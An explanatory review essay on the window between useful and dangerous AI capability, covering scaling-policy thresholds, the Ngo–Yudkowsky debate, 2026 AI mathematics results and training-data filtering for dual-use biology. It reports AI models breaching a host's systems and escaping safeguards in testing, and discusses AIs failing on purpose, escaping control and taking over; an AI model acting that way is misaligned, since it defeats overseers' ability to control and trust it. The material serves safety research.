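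Nobody has published the stage-by-stage estimates that such a rule needs. Sophisticated modern attacks are too rare to provide outcomes for checking estimates, and no single test covers the whole sequence, leaves room for stronger models to improve and has outside validation. Trials with experts at Anthropic come closest. They measured uplift of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, against a warning level of 2, but the samples were small and the company gave no confidence intervals. The paper therefore specifies what a biological threshold should look like without claiming that anyone could apply it today. It also notes that automated laboratories and AI design tools are eroding the practical barriers.

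### Danger as speed

For AI R&D automation, Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead of expected harm, because there is no precedent from which to estimate the harm. They set their threshold at progress at least five times as fast as the established trend for at least three months, based on a comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own wording. Anthropic's doubled speed, sustained for a year, would produce 24 months of progress in 12. OpenAI's fivefold speed would produce 15 months of progress in three, if "several months" means three. Both amount to a gain of 12 months. Anterola and colleagues choose the fivefold version as the minimum because it triggers only at more advanced capabilities.

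The rule is applied using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, the top score among its models rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Mythos Preview. That is about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16, so the model did not cross the threshold.

The two companies' thresholds are equivalent only for those particular durations. A company that sustained triple its previous pace would gain two extra years of progress every year without ever reaching fivefold speed. The rule is also backward-looking, an acknowledged limitation, because a model's score reflects research done before that model was available to help. A floor that companies will accept and outsiders can check is worth having, but an acceleration that most people would call dramatic could fail to trigger this one.

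### Defences, access and permissions

A model can be above the upper edge in one setting and below it in another. Better defences raise the edge, as in the example of Heron's network attack. A model that only a few vetted customers can use gives criminals little help, unless someone steals it. Permissions matter most when the AI acts alone. An agent that can only read documents has fewer ways to do damage than one that can run code, spend money and connect to the internet. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how heavily a system is relied on and what it can access, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more authority.

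The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this idea further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and locate the danger mainly in power. They expect people to grant that power cautiously, because a system would have to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. On this view, people largely choose where the upper edge of the window lies. Limits on what AI systems may do, monitoring, and institutions that can absorb failures could keep a very capable system from becoming very dangerous.

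A capable enough system may obtain power that nobody granted it. It could exploit a flaw in the software that confines it, steal a password or persuade an employee. According to Axios, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and models from several laboratories escaped their safeguards during testing. The expected-harm calculation that made internal use look like the safe option counts only harm by human attackers, so it leaves out harm caused by the model itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) draws attention to the risks of developing and testing models internally.

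Narayanan and Kapoor's side can fairly answer that escaping a faulty test environment is far from holding power against people who are trying to take it back, and that better containment is an ordinary engineering task. That answer is convincing for today's systems, but it becomes weaker as AIs get better at finding flaws that engineers miss. It also depends on people continuing to grant power cautiously, and a company can hand over a good deal of power without deciding to, as it loses sight of parts of its own work. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that as it uses its model Claude to speed up its own work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes".

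### A worked case: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, the company treated Opus 5.5 as past its threshold for helping novices with known chemical and biological weapons, but not as past its thresholds for novel weapons or for a sustained doubling of AI progress.

A model can be treated as past a threshold without having been measured as past it. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote of a predecessor, Opus 4.7, that it was hard to be confident whether the model met the threshold for known weapons. The company has applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. Opus 5.5 might therefore be somewhat below the real threshold, with safeguards applied earlier than necessary. Applying them too early is a less harmful mistake than applying them too late, but a precautionary classification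 is poor evidence of how much a novice could actually do with the model.

The finding on novel weapons depends on wording that Anthropic changed in 2026. In April the threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" moderately resourced, expert-backed teams. Anthropic conceded that Opus 4.7 and many other models already met this threshold if it was read literally. By July the threshold required a model to stand in for specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. The team in this version has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the weapons must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Opus 5.5 falls short of the July threshold but would probably have met the April one, read literally. The new text describes the feared harm better, and Anthropic had said in advance that it would revise the old one, but the revision moved the upper edge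 of the window without any change in what models could do.

The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speed-up in AI progress of at least 1.5 times. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which it explains with an example in which a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, or nine times the effective resources. Because the gains compound, twice the rate of progress would bring 81 times the resources. By the same arithmetic, 1.5 times the rate would bring 27 times, which is a large acceleration but short of the threshold. Anthropic's July wording had also made the threshold slightly harder to meet, by requiring progress to be double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much AI help.

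This threshold may soon have been crossed. In November, METR reported that scores for Anthropic's models had been growing at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued in a personal capacity that the threshold had already been crossed. According to Zinner, METR had earlier thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against it.

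On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The pace of that research depends on staff, computing power and every model in use, including unreleased ones. A company can therefore reach this upper edge without any released model having crossed it, and no test of Opus 5.5 alone could have shown how close Anthropic was.

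## Does good research need the same abilities as dangerous action?

An alignment MVP would have to choose its own questions, plan work over weeks and get around unexpected obstacles, and so would an AI trying to disempower humanity. If both tasks depend on the same abilities, developers may be unable to build the MVP without also building an AI that could take over. If the tasks need different abilities, or different levels of the same ones, developers might be able to build the MVP first.

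Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of their September 2021 conversation on this question. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to describe anything he said there as his main argument, because he had chosen his points to answer Ngo's.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky starts from the idea that solving a hard problem means searching for actions whose results score well against some goal. A chemist looking for a synthesis and a general looking for a way past an enemy's defences have different knowledge, but they search for plans in a similar way.

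Developers train an AI by gradient descent, which adjusts its internal numbers until it does well on examples. Yudkowsky thinks that the methods this procedure finds for one hard problem will carry over to others. By analogy, he says, a developer can't make a system very good at driving red cars while leaving it unable to drive blue ones, because nearly the same patterns serve for both. At best, the developer could get it to refuse to drive blue cars.

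Yudkowsky's evidence came from people and from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Humans have a brain region for vision but none for designing cars, yet they design cars. The economist Robin Hanson had argued in an earlier debate that developers would have to train AI separately for many specific domains. GPT-3 generalised more, and with a simpler design, than even he had predicted.

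If this is right, an AI that becomes far better than people at research also acquires much of what it would need to plan a takeover, even if it has never practised one. Yudkowsky expected the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous to depend on the kind of research, with the danger coming latest in theorem proving and much sooner in anything that could make a profit or save the world.

The comparison with cars illustrates the claim but doesn't support it, because deceiving a government is not obviously like proving a theorem in the way that driving a blue car is like driving a red one. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never had much luck explaining what such tasks share. He argued instead that people who don't know what two tasks have in common will overestimate how easily an AI could have one ability without the other. Ngo answered that ignorance can also cause the opposite error,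 because people who don't know how separate abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any mind able to see could also hear. Ignorance of how the abilities work therefore isn't enough to show whether an AI could have one without the other.

### Why alignment research might be worse than mathematics

A computer can check a formal proof step by step, and the system that writes the proof needn't model the physical world. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why using AI for science is more dangerous than using it to prove theorems. People have to be able to follow and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it usually has to design experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built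 nor run wouldn't need to design experiments. He thought such a system might be less dangerous than an active scientist, though more dangerous than a prover.

He put alignment research at the far end of this range because he thought it would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, abilities that would also help it build a stronger successor and manipulate people. If someone had to use a lethally capable AI, he would rather they had it engineer molecular machines than solve alignment. In a later exchange with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, he compared asking a safely weak system for world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water".

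Ngo thought that a scientist needs some ability to plan for effects in the world, but much less than a chief executive does, and that an AI could have only a little of it. Yudkowsky replied that most of the difficulty is in getting any of this ability at all, just as a sixteenth-century doctor who wanted a single mRNA vaccine would need almost everything required to make millions.

That reply works if planning is useless until all of it is in place, like a vaccine factory, but less well if planning comes in degrees, like stamina. Shah thought this was part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He expected AIs' methods to become gradually less shallow, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change from many rules of thumb to real planning.

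### What Ngo thought an AI could lack

Ngo began by distinguishing understanding the world from pursuing goals in it. Developers train language models mainly to make predictions. A system trained that way might understand the world better than any human and still lack many of the mechanisms people use to pursue goals.

He also argued that evolution selected humans very little for science and a great deal for competing for status and control within their tribes. An AI that matched Einstein at science should therefore be considerably easier to build than one equally talented at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said Ngo would keep overestimating how far developers could push an AI's scientific ability before the ability to take over appeared.

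Long-term memory was Ngo's most concrete example of a missing skill. An AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might interpret the data brilliantly and still lose track of what it was doing over a month, because nothing in its training rewarded it for remembering that long. Yudkowsky answered with Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of roughly 380 tokens that then worked on about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by this tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised by a hundredfold one.

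If an AI trained on eight-hour experiments can stay on course for ten times as long, it can work for 80 hours, or two working weeks. If it can stay on course for a hundred times as long, it can work for 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, which is perhaps enough for a serious plot. Developers also have a commercial reason to train AIs directly on long tasks, and if they do, AIs wouldn't lack the ability to stay on course for long.

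In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen describes giving up a position close to Ngo's. He had reasoned that language models were useful despite seeming to have no goals, so people could keep using them without worrying about their goals. He still thinks this was roughly true of existing models, but now thinks he was wrong to extend it to models capable of research. To get past a new obstacle and still succeed, a system must choose its actions based on where they lead, which he counts as a form of goal-directedness.

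Gillen's argument is persuasive for long projects, but it establishes less than Yudkowsky's conclusion requires. A system can choose experiments to answer a question without caring what happens in the world afterwards. Whether training would keep its goals that limited is a question about propensity.

### Where the two converge

Later summaries of the dispute often leave out a concession by Yudkowsky. When Ngo asked whether his view ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, he said it ruled out very little. For example, he said a system might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by learning a vast number of fairly shallow proof patterns through self-play and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He added that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem could save the world, he would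 drop everything and work on that.

He made a similar concession about general systems that were weak enough. He usually regards the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein as tiny compared with the range of possible minds, but here he thought it mattered. He thought an AI at the village idiot's level, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but one at Einstein's level worried him more.

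So both men accept that there is some window for mathematics, but they disagree about whether anything inside it is worth having. Yudkowsky could not think of a pivotal act that consists only of proving theorems, and he saw little overlap between alignment research and machine-readable proofs. Ngo was imagining an AI with a deeper scientific understanding than the shallow theorem prover, and he thought its alignment research could be enough.

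AI may not stay within the range of human intelligence for long. *The Problem*, an essay making the pessimistic case, points out that the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, while adding computing power can be as simple as connecting more chips. There is therefore little reason to expect AI progress to pause for long around the level of the best human scientists.

A commenter on the published conversation argued that Yudkowsky's own beliefs imply a window. Yudkowsky thinks people can usefully work on alignment but can't usefully attempt a pivotal act directly. The commenter inferred that there should be a range of ability, starting just above the human level, in which an AI does superhuman alignment research but still can't perform a pivotal act. The commenter allowed that AI development might cross this range very quickly.

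The inference seems sound, but it doesn't show that there is a safe window. People haven't solved alignment, so an AI slightly better than them at alignment research would still be far from solving it. The range also ends where an AI can perform a pivotal act, and an AI might be able to do catastrophic damage before it could do something so large and controlled.

### One scale can still have two edges

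Christiano's reply, the seventh disagreement in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, is about timing and doesn't depend on separating research abilities from dangerous ones. He expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He grants that this doesn't solve the problem, since AIs may fail where people have failed. But it undercuts the argument that AI improving itself would quickly lead developers to lethal systems, because the same improvement would also speed up alignment research.

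Even if research and takeover drew on the same ability, research might need less of it. Many people can run a useful experiment, but almost no one could seize a country. Christiano gives two reasons to expect useful but weaker systems before dangerous ones. First, developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, so training would tend to select against an AI that hid its abilities, and an AI able to build molecular machines would come after others that could do slightly less. Second, he expects early AIs to manage large projects by combining skills learned on small tasks that give quick feedback, at first alongside many humans. No single system would then have to plan the whole project.

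Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, wrote a critical review of Christiano's list. She objected that an AI trained where data are plentiful could fail on purpose when applied where data are scarce. She also suspected that AI research may be easier to automate than alignment research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* shares this suspicion, and adds that capabilities researchers can try again after a failure, while an alignment failure may be permanent.

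Kosoy mainly objected to Christiano's assumption that self-improvement is an ability like any other. Christiano had earlier modelled AI progress with the equation *dx*/*dt* = *x*², in which a more capable AI improves faster. Its solution, *x* = 1/(*T* − *t*), rises smoothly and becomes infinite at time *T*. Kosoy suggested using two such curves, one for AI that helps with research in ordinary ways and one for AI designed specifically to improve itself, and following whichever is higher.

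Suppose the first curve has *T* = 20 years and the second is *x* = 1/(5(12 − *t*)), which grows five times as fast at any given level. Both equal 0.1 at year 10. If AI progress switches from the first curve to the second at that point, capability doesn't jump, but the explosion is now two years away instead of ten. Kosoy has theoretical models that support an early switch like this, though the numbers here are only for illustration. If she is right, the window would be as wide as Christiano expects in capability but much shorter in time.

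### Smart enough to help, too weak to rebel

Later pessimists have moved the argument from planning to self-knowledge. Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment*, discusses Greenblatt's scenario in which AIs surpass the best human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital fields, and are aligned well enough to try hard even on work that nobody can easily check.

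Rogero thinks that abilities like these, combined with the speed and number of modern AI systems, might be enough for a takeover. He also doubts that such AIs would stay loyal. Human instructions are full of conflicts and gaps, so an AI that follows them well must be good at reconciling competing aims, and it could apply that skill to its own aims. Its job is also to spend years of subjective time thinking about what motivates AIs, so it would very likely notice that its motives differ from its developers'.

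He doubts that weaker systems would be useful enough. In his view, an AI able to solve alignment but unable to rebel is an "unstable equilibrium at best". Even if such an AI were possible, developers would have to reach a narrow range of capability using imprecise methods, and he expects companies racing for capability to overshoot it.

Greenblatt agrees that AIs of this kind would pose a serious threat and would come to understand their own motives. He also agrees that they could probably take over without further advances if people deployed them widely for several years without strong precautions. He thinks people might get a lot of helpful work out of AIs too weak to rebel successfully while keeping them under control, but he doesn't claim that developers could fully automate safety research with them.

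Greenblatt disputes the assumption that the AIs' goals would be bad. He thinks it reasonably likely that AIs at this level wouldn't plot against people even after thinking hard about their own situation, and he expects that further work could improve the odds. Rogero answered that anyone who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals wouldn't need it to solve alignment. That holds only if "aligned" means the same thing for an AI that does safety research as for a vastly superhuman one. Rogero asked whether Greenblatt meant an AI that steers entirely by human values, even on reflection. He meant one that robustly does what its developers intend while they rely on it for safety research, and he thinks this may be much easier to achieve than aligning a vastly superhuman system.

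In the same discussion, Buck Shlegeris said he normally imagines getting useful work out of AIs that know they are misaligned. Rogero replied that an AI able to solve alignment could probably escape control as well. Simon Lermen compared alignment to an excavation that might meet only sand or might hit bedrock. If alignment takes breakthroughs of genius (the bedrock), no amount of ordinary expert labour would solve it, and the sweet spot would shrink.

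The exchange between Greenblatt and Rogero suggests that the window is narrower than optimists sometimes claim. Both put an AI that replaces all human safety researchers beyond the window's upper edge, where people would have to trust its aims. They still disagree about how much a weaker AI could contribute, including to making the stronger one trustworthy.

### How closely abilities rise together

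Greenblatt assumes in his scenario that no ability essential to research will lag so far behind the others that the AI is wildly superhuman at everything else by the time that ability is good enough. Suppose research needs a level of 7 in each of four abilities, and the weakest stays five points behind the strongest. When the weakest reaches 7, the strongest is at 12. An uneven profile can therefore close the window as well as open it, depending on which abilities are ahead.

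Researchers have measured how closely abilities move together on standard tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal-component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible, to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first such sum captured about half of the variation, and the benchmarks that mattered most, from coding to advanced mathematics, all had positive weights of similar size. On human intelligence tests, the equivalent sum typically captures 40% to 60%, a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman first noticed in 1904.

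Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how pairs of benchmarks rank AI models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding.

Yudkowsky would predict these numbers, but other explanations fit them too. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives everything, from a "contingent" one, in which developers work on each skill separately because customers want them all. If a company released a model every year and improved its law and its coding with unrelated training data, its models would rank in the same order on both skills, with a rank correlation of 1, even though neither skill had helped the other. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

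The analysis hints at the contingent world. A second, much weaker pattern separated Anthropic's Claude models, which were unusually good at operating computers and doing office tasks, from models that were better at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence, and the data predate the models of 2026. Still, the pattern roughly matches Ngo's distinction between solving mathematical problems and acting over many steps.

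Other analyses disagree on how many underlying abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. It attributes the conflict partly to test collections that cover too little. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* finds that a single scale doesn't fit once human scores are added, because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI.

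High correlations between benchmark scores are good evidence that skills aren't fully separate, but fairly weak evidence that there is only a single skill. We can't learn much about takeover from them, because standard benchmarks don't test whether a model can pursue an aim against people who are trying to stop it.

### The mathematics of 2026

Both men expected the abilities needed for good research and for dangerous action to be easiest to separate in mathematics, and in 2026 it became possible to check. In August, OpenAI announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, saying that each resolved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's statement that an internal version of its next major model, Astra, found them. The search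 used about $2,000 worth of tokens.

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions and carries a $1 million prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

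OpenAI made the largest release on 6 October, posting 722 preprints on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error in one of the three also affected the other two. According to Mint, the company revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

Two months later, most of this work still hasn't been independently checked. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries that some of the remaining proofs may contain serious errors. OpenAI says its model failed to solve thousands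 of other problems but hasn't published them, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate.

Lean is very good at catching false steps, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

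OpenAI's later claim about Yang–Mills theory, the basis of much of particle physics, had a similar gap between what was proved and what it meant. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit (2026) says the physicists assessing the 1,147-page manuscript mainly checked that the Lean version matched the written claims. He disputes OpenAI's account of what those claims mean in physics.

Understanding has lagged too. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays a late-November report that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture was still unverified. A number theorist whose own work the proof simplifies doubted that anyone understood it. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic announced in November. Some Lean specialists had said they were fully confident in it, though it was still being assessed.

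Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relays a December report that outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that an OpenAI proof about the limits of computer circuits also settles a harder problem than the one the model had worked on.

The formally checked results are an impressive body of research even after a heavy discount for errors and publicity, and people are still in charge. That fits Ngo's expectation that mathematics could go a long way on its own. Yudkowsky also allowed for this, but he had pictured a specialised prover with shallow patterns. The August results came from a general-purpose model, which gives some support to his view that training produces broad abilities. Astra's mathematics also shows that breadth and research skill can both rise a long way before an AI disempowers anyone, even allowing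 for the Hugging Face breach. It doesn't show that these models couldn't do worse if they tried, because the absence of an attempt is weak evidence of inability.

### Which steps hold up

A moderate form of Yudkowsky's claim that training yields general methods has held up. The same models can now do research mathematics, programming and much else. Nobody has shown how much of this breadth comes from shared methods and how much from buying training data for each skill.

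Gillen's reasoning makes it plausible that long and unpredictable research needs a system that chooses actions for their consequences. The mathematics results don't test this well because, although a proof attempt takes many steps, the goal is fixed, no one works against the system, and a computer checks whether the proof is correct. Kosoy had warned that formal proof is a poor model of general reasoning, which works by experimenting and building explanations.

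Mathematicians' complaints support the claim that alignment research is much harder to separate from danger than theorem proving. They complained most about the work that Lean can't check, such as explaining an idea, matching a formal statement to its meaning and judging what a result is worth. Alignment research depends heavily on this kind of judgement. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* adds that AI safety and AI research may share the same bottlenecks, including messy conceptual reasoning and tasks with no clear right answer.

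The need for such judgement is a reason to think an AI must be much more capable to be useful for alignment research than to prove theorems. It doesn't yet show that an AI would become dangerous before reaching that level. For that, Yudkowsky's argument also requires that an AI good at hard-to-check research would be good enough at long-range planning and manipulation to defeat people who were watching it. Later evidence has neither confirmed nor refuted this claim. Testing it would require a reliable measure of ability at hard-to-check research to compare with scores for planning and persuasion. That ability is hard to measure because the research is hard to check.

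## Can a system have the useful abilities without the dangerous ones?

Developers can try to separate useful abilities from dangerous ones, aiming for a system that still does the wanted work but is much less able to cause harm. Researchers have tried building systems for a single job, keeping dangerous material out of a general model's training data, removing dangerous knowledge after training, and limiting how independently a system can act.

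### Systems built for one job

The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence (how skilled they are in a given domain). Its contributors consider systems that are strong in all three the hardest to align or control. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is extremely skilled in one domain but has no autonomy and almost no generality. It helps biologists a great deal, but it could not disempower humanity on its own because it neither plans nor acts. The window between useful and dangerous capability is therefore very wide when the use is predicting protein shapes and the danger is an AI disempowering humanity.

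Specialised biology models could help people design dangerous pathogens, and their developers usually release them for anyone to download and modify. For this reason, Evo 2's developers left many viral genomes out of its training data, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of exclusion. The researchers trained the protein model ESM-2 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned), with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the ranking was scored by its correlation with laboratory measurements. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose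 by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071. On other proteins the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

Filtering removed about two-thirds of the improvement on viral proteins and almost none of the improvement elsewhere. That is fairly good separation, but it was uneven. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, and some other virus families barely changed. The share of the viral improvement that survived is also uncertain, at about 36% with a 95% interval of 13% to 60%.

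The filtered model kept getting better at viral proteins as it grew, despite having been trained on none. The gap between the two models widened because the unfiltered one improved faster. But the upper edge of the window depends on what a model can do, not on how far it trails an unfiltered one. Heron, the invented agent, started at level 3 in laboratory biology and needed level 6 to guide a novice to a pathogen. If each new version normally gained one point, the third would reach the edge. If filtering cut each gain to 36% of a point, the ninth would, so filtering would make the window much wider but not permanent.

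### Keeping material out of a general model

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, when they learn to predict text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving out text on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, would leave a model ignorant of it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on all of it. For the others, they flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones.

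The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the main training set. A gentler filter did the same in the main phase, but in the short final phase it sent flagged documents to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons but not hazardous in themselves. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, close to the 50% at which the researchers had decided to stop training their unfiltered model. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

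On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did somewhat worse than the unfiltered model on the repaired multiple-choice questions, though methods applied after training lowered those scores further. The researchers saw no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense. The filtered models remained ignorant through 10,000 steps of attempts to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times as many as the best methods applied after training could withstand. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms.

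Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to filter training data more precisely by removing individual tokens rather than whole documents. A model could then still learn from the rest of a history article that contained a sentence about a disease. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject they wanted to keep, and trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

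Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of language models' training data. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead of individual tokens, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but they were only slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in more distant subjects. The gap in medical ability grew with model size.

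Filtered models can still learn to refuse questions on the subject removed from their training data, despite the reasonable worry that a model might need to know about a subject to recognise and refuse dangerous questions on it. After training to refuse medical questions, models whose training data had tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. This kind of refusal only requires a model to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, which the filtered models could apparently do.

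Results from AI companies are more mixed. In 2025, Anthropic trained pairs of models with and without text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering out this text cut the models' advantage over random guessing on harmful questions by 33%, while preserving useful abilities. If guessing scores 25% and the unfiltered model scores 40%, the filtered model would score about 35%, still 10 points above guessing.

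Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, has since explained why the company decided filtering wasn't the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. Removing only directly relevant information had small effects, and broader filtering had mixed ones. Making a model truly unhelpful for weapons would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the model became much less useful for science. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien finds it hard to reconcile the positive results with negative ones from OpenAI, and calls for more public research.

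Part of the conflict probably comes from different standards of success. O'Brien and colleagues wanted small models to fail questions about facts. Anthropic needed a far more capable model, with access to search tools, to give a novice no real help. Wei gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the loss in scientific ability came from the subject itself and how much from the filters the company tried.

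### Facts, skills and documents

The experiments mostly tested knowledge. Facts about a particular virus appear in a small share of documents, so researchers can find and remove them. But the ability to plan an experiment, notice an error or combine results from several papers comes from training on almost everything, so no one can leave that material out and still have a useful research assistant.

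A capable model might also work out facts that nobody taught it. A commenter on O'Brien's post argued that a model so easily kept from dangerous knowledge can't be very smart, since a smart one would generalise from the chemistry and biology it does know. This is plausible, since people worked out all of the existing dangerous knowledge themselves. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), researchers still need to learn when models can acquire dangerous capabilities from innocuous data, and how this changes with scale. Rathi and Radford say their encouraging trend might reverse in much larger models, which might learn a great deal from the few relevant examples that slip through. They add that such a model would have to do much of its reasoning in writing, where a monitor could catch it.

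A model that lacks dangerous knowledge and can't derive it may still get it from documents. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard on their own but easy with a summary of the right paper. Given the summaries, models whose training data had been filtered did well. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document could read it without an AI, so the AI would add little. That is true of a single clear passage, but less so of forty technical papers that a novice can't follow.

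Circuit breaking, which researchers apply after pretraining, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful examples while trying to preserve its processing of harmless ones. Unlike filtering, it made models bad at using the supplied passages. Models with both protections held up best overall.

Filtering training data seems to work poorly on propensities. Models trained on text without toxic material have sometimes been easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge, so a model can still be toxic after examples of it are removed. If so, filtering could keep a model too ignorant to do a particular harm, but developers couldn't rely on it to make the model unwilling.

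### Removing knowledge afterwards

Developers would often prefer to change a model they already have, because training a frontier model twice is extremely expensive. Methods that suppress particular knowledge in a finished model are called machine unlearning. This is difficult because ordinary training doesn't store each subject in a separate part of the model. The removed knowledge can sometimes be restored, more easily after unlearning than after filtering the training data, though even filtering took few resources to reverse in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models.

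Some researchers therefore try to organize a model's knowledge during training so that they can cleanly remove the dangerous parts later. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, developed with AE Studio, that adds a separate module for each dual-use subject. Training on virology changes only the virology module, though the model can still use its general knowledge to make predictions. Deleting the module removes the ability about as well as filtering the training data would have.

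The researchers used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Each subject has a module that can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 2⁴, or 16, possible versions of the model. A vetted laboratory could use a version with the virology module while the public used one without it. The method matched filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and deleting a module didn't harm general performance.

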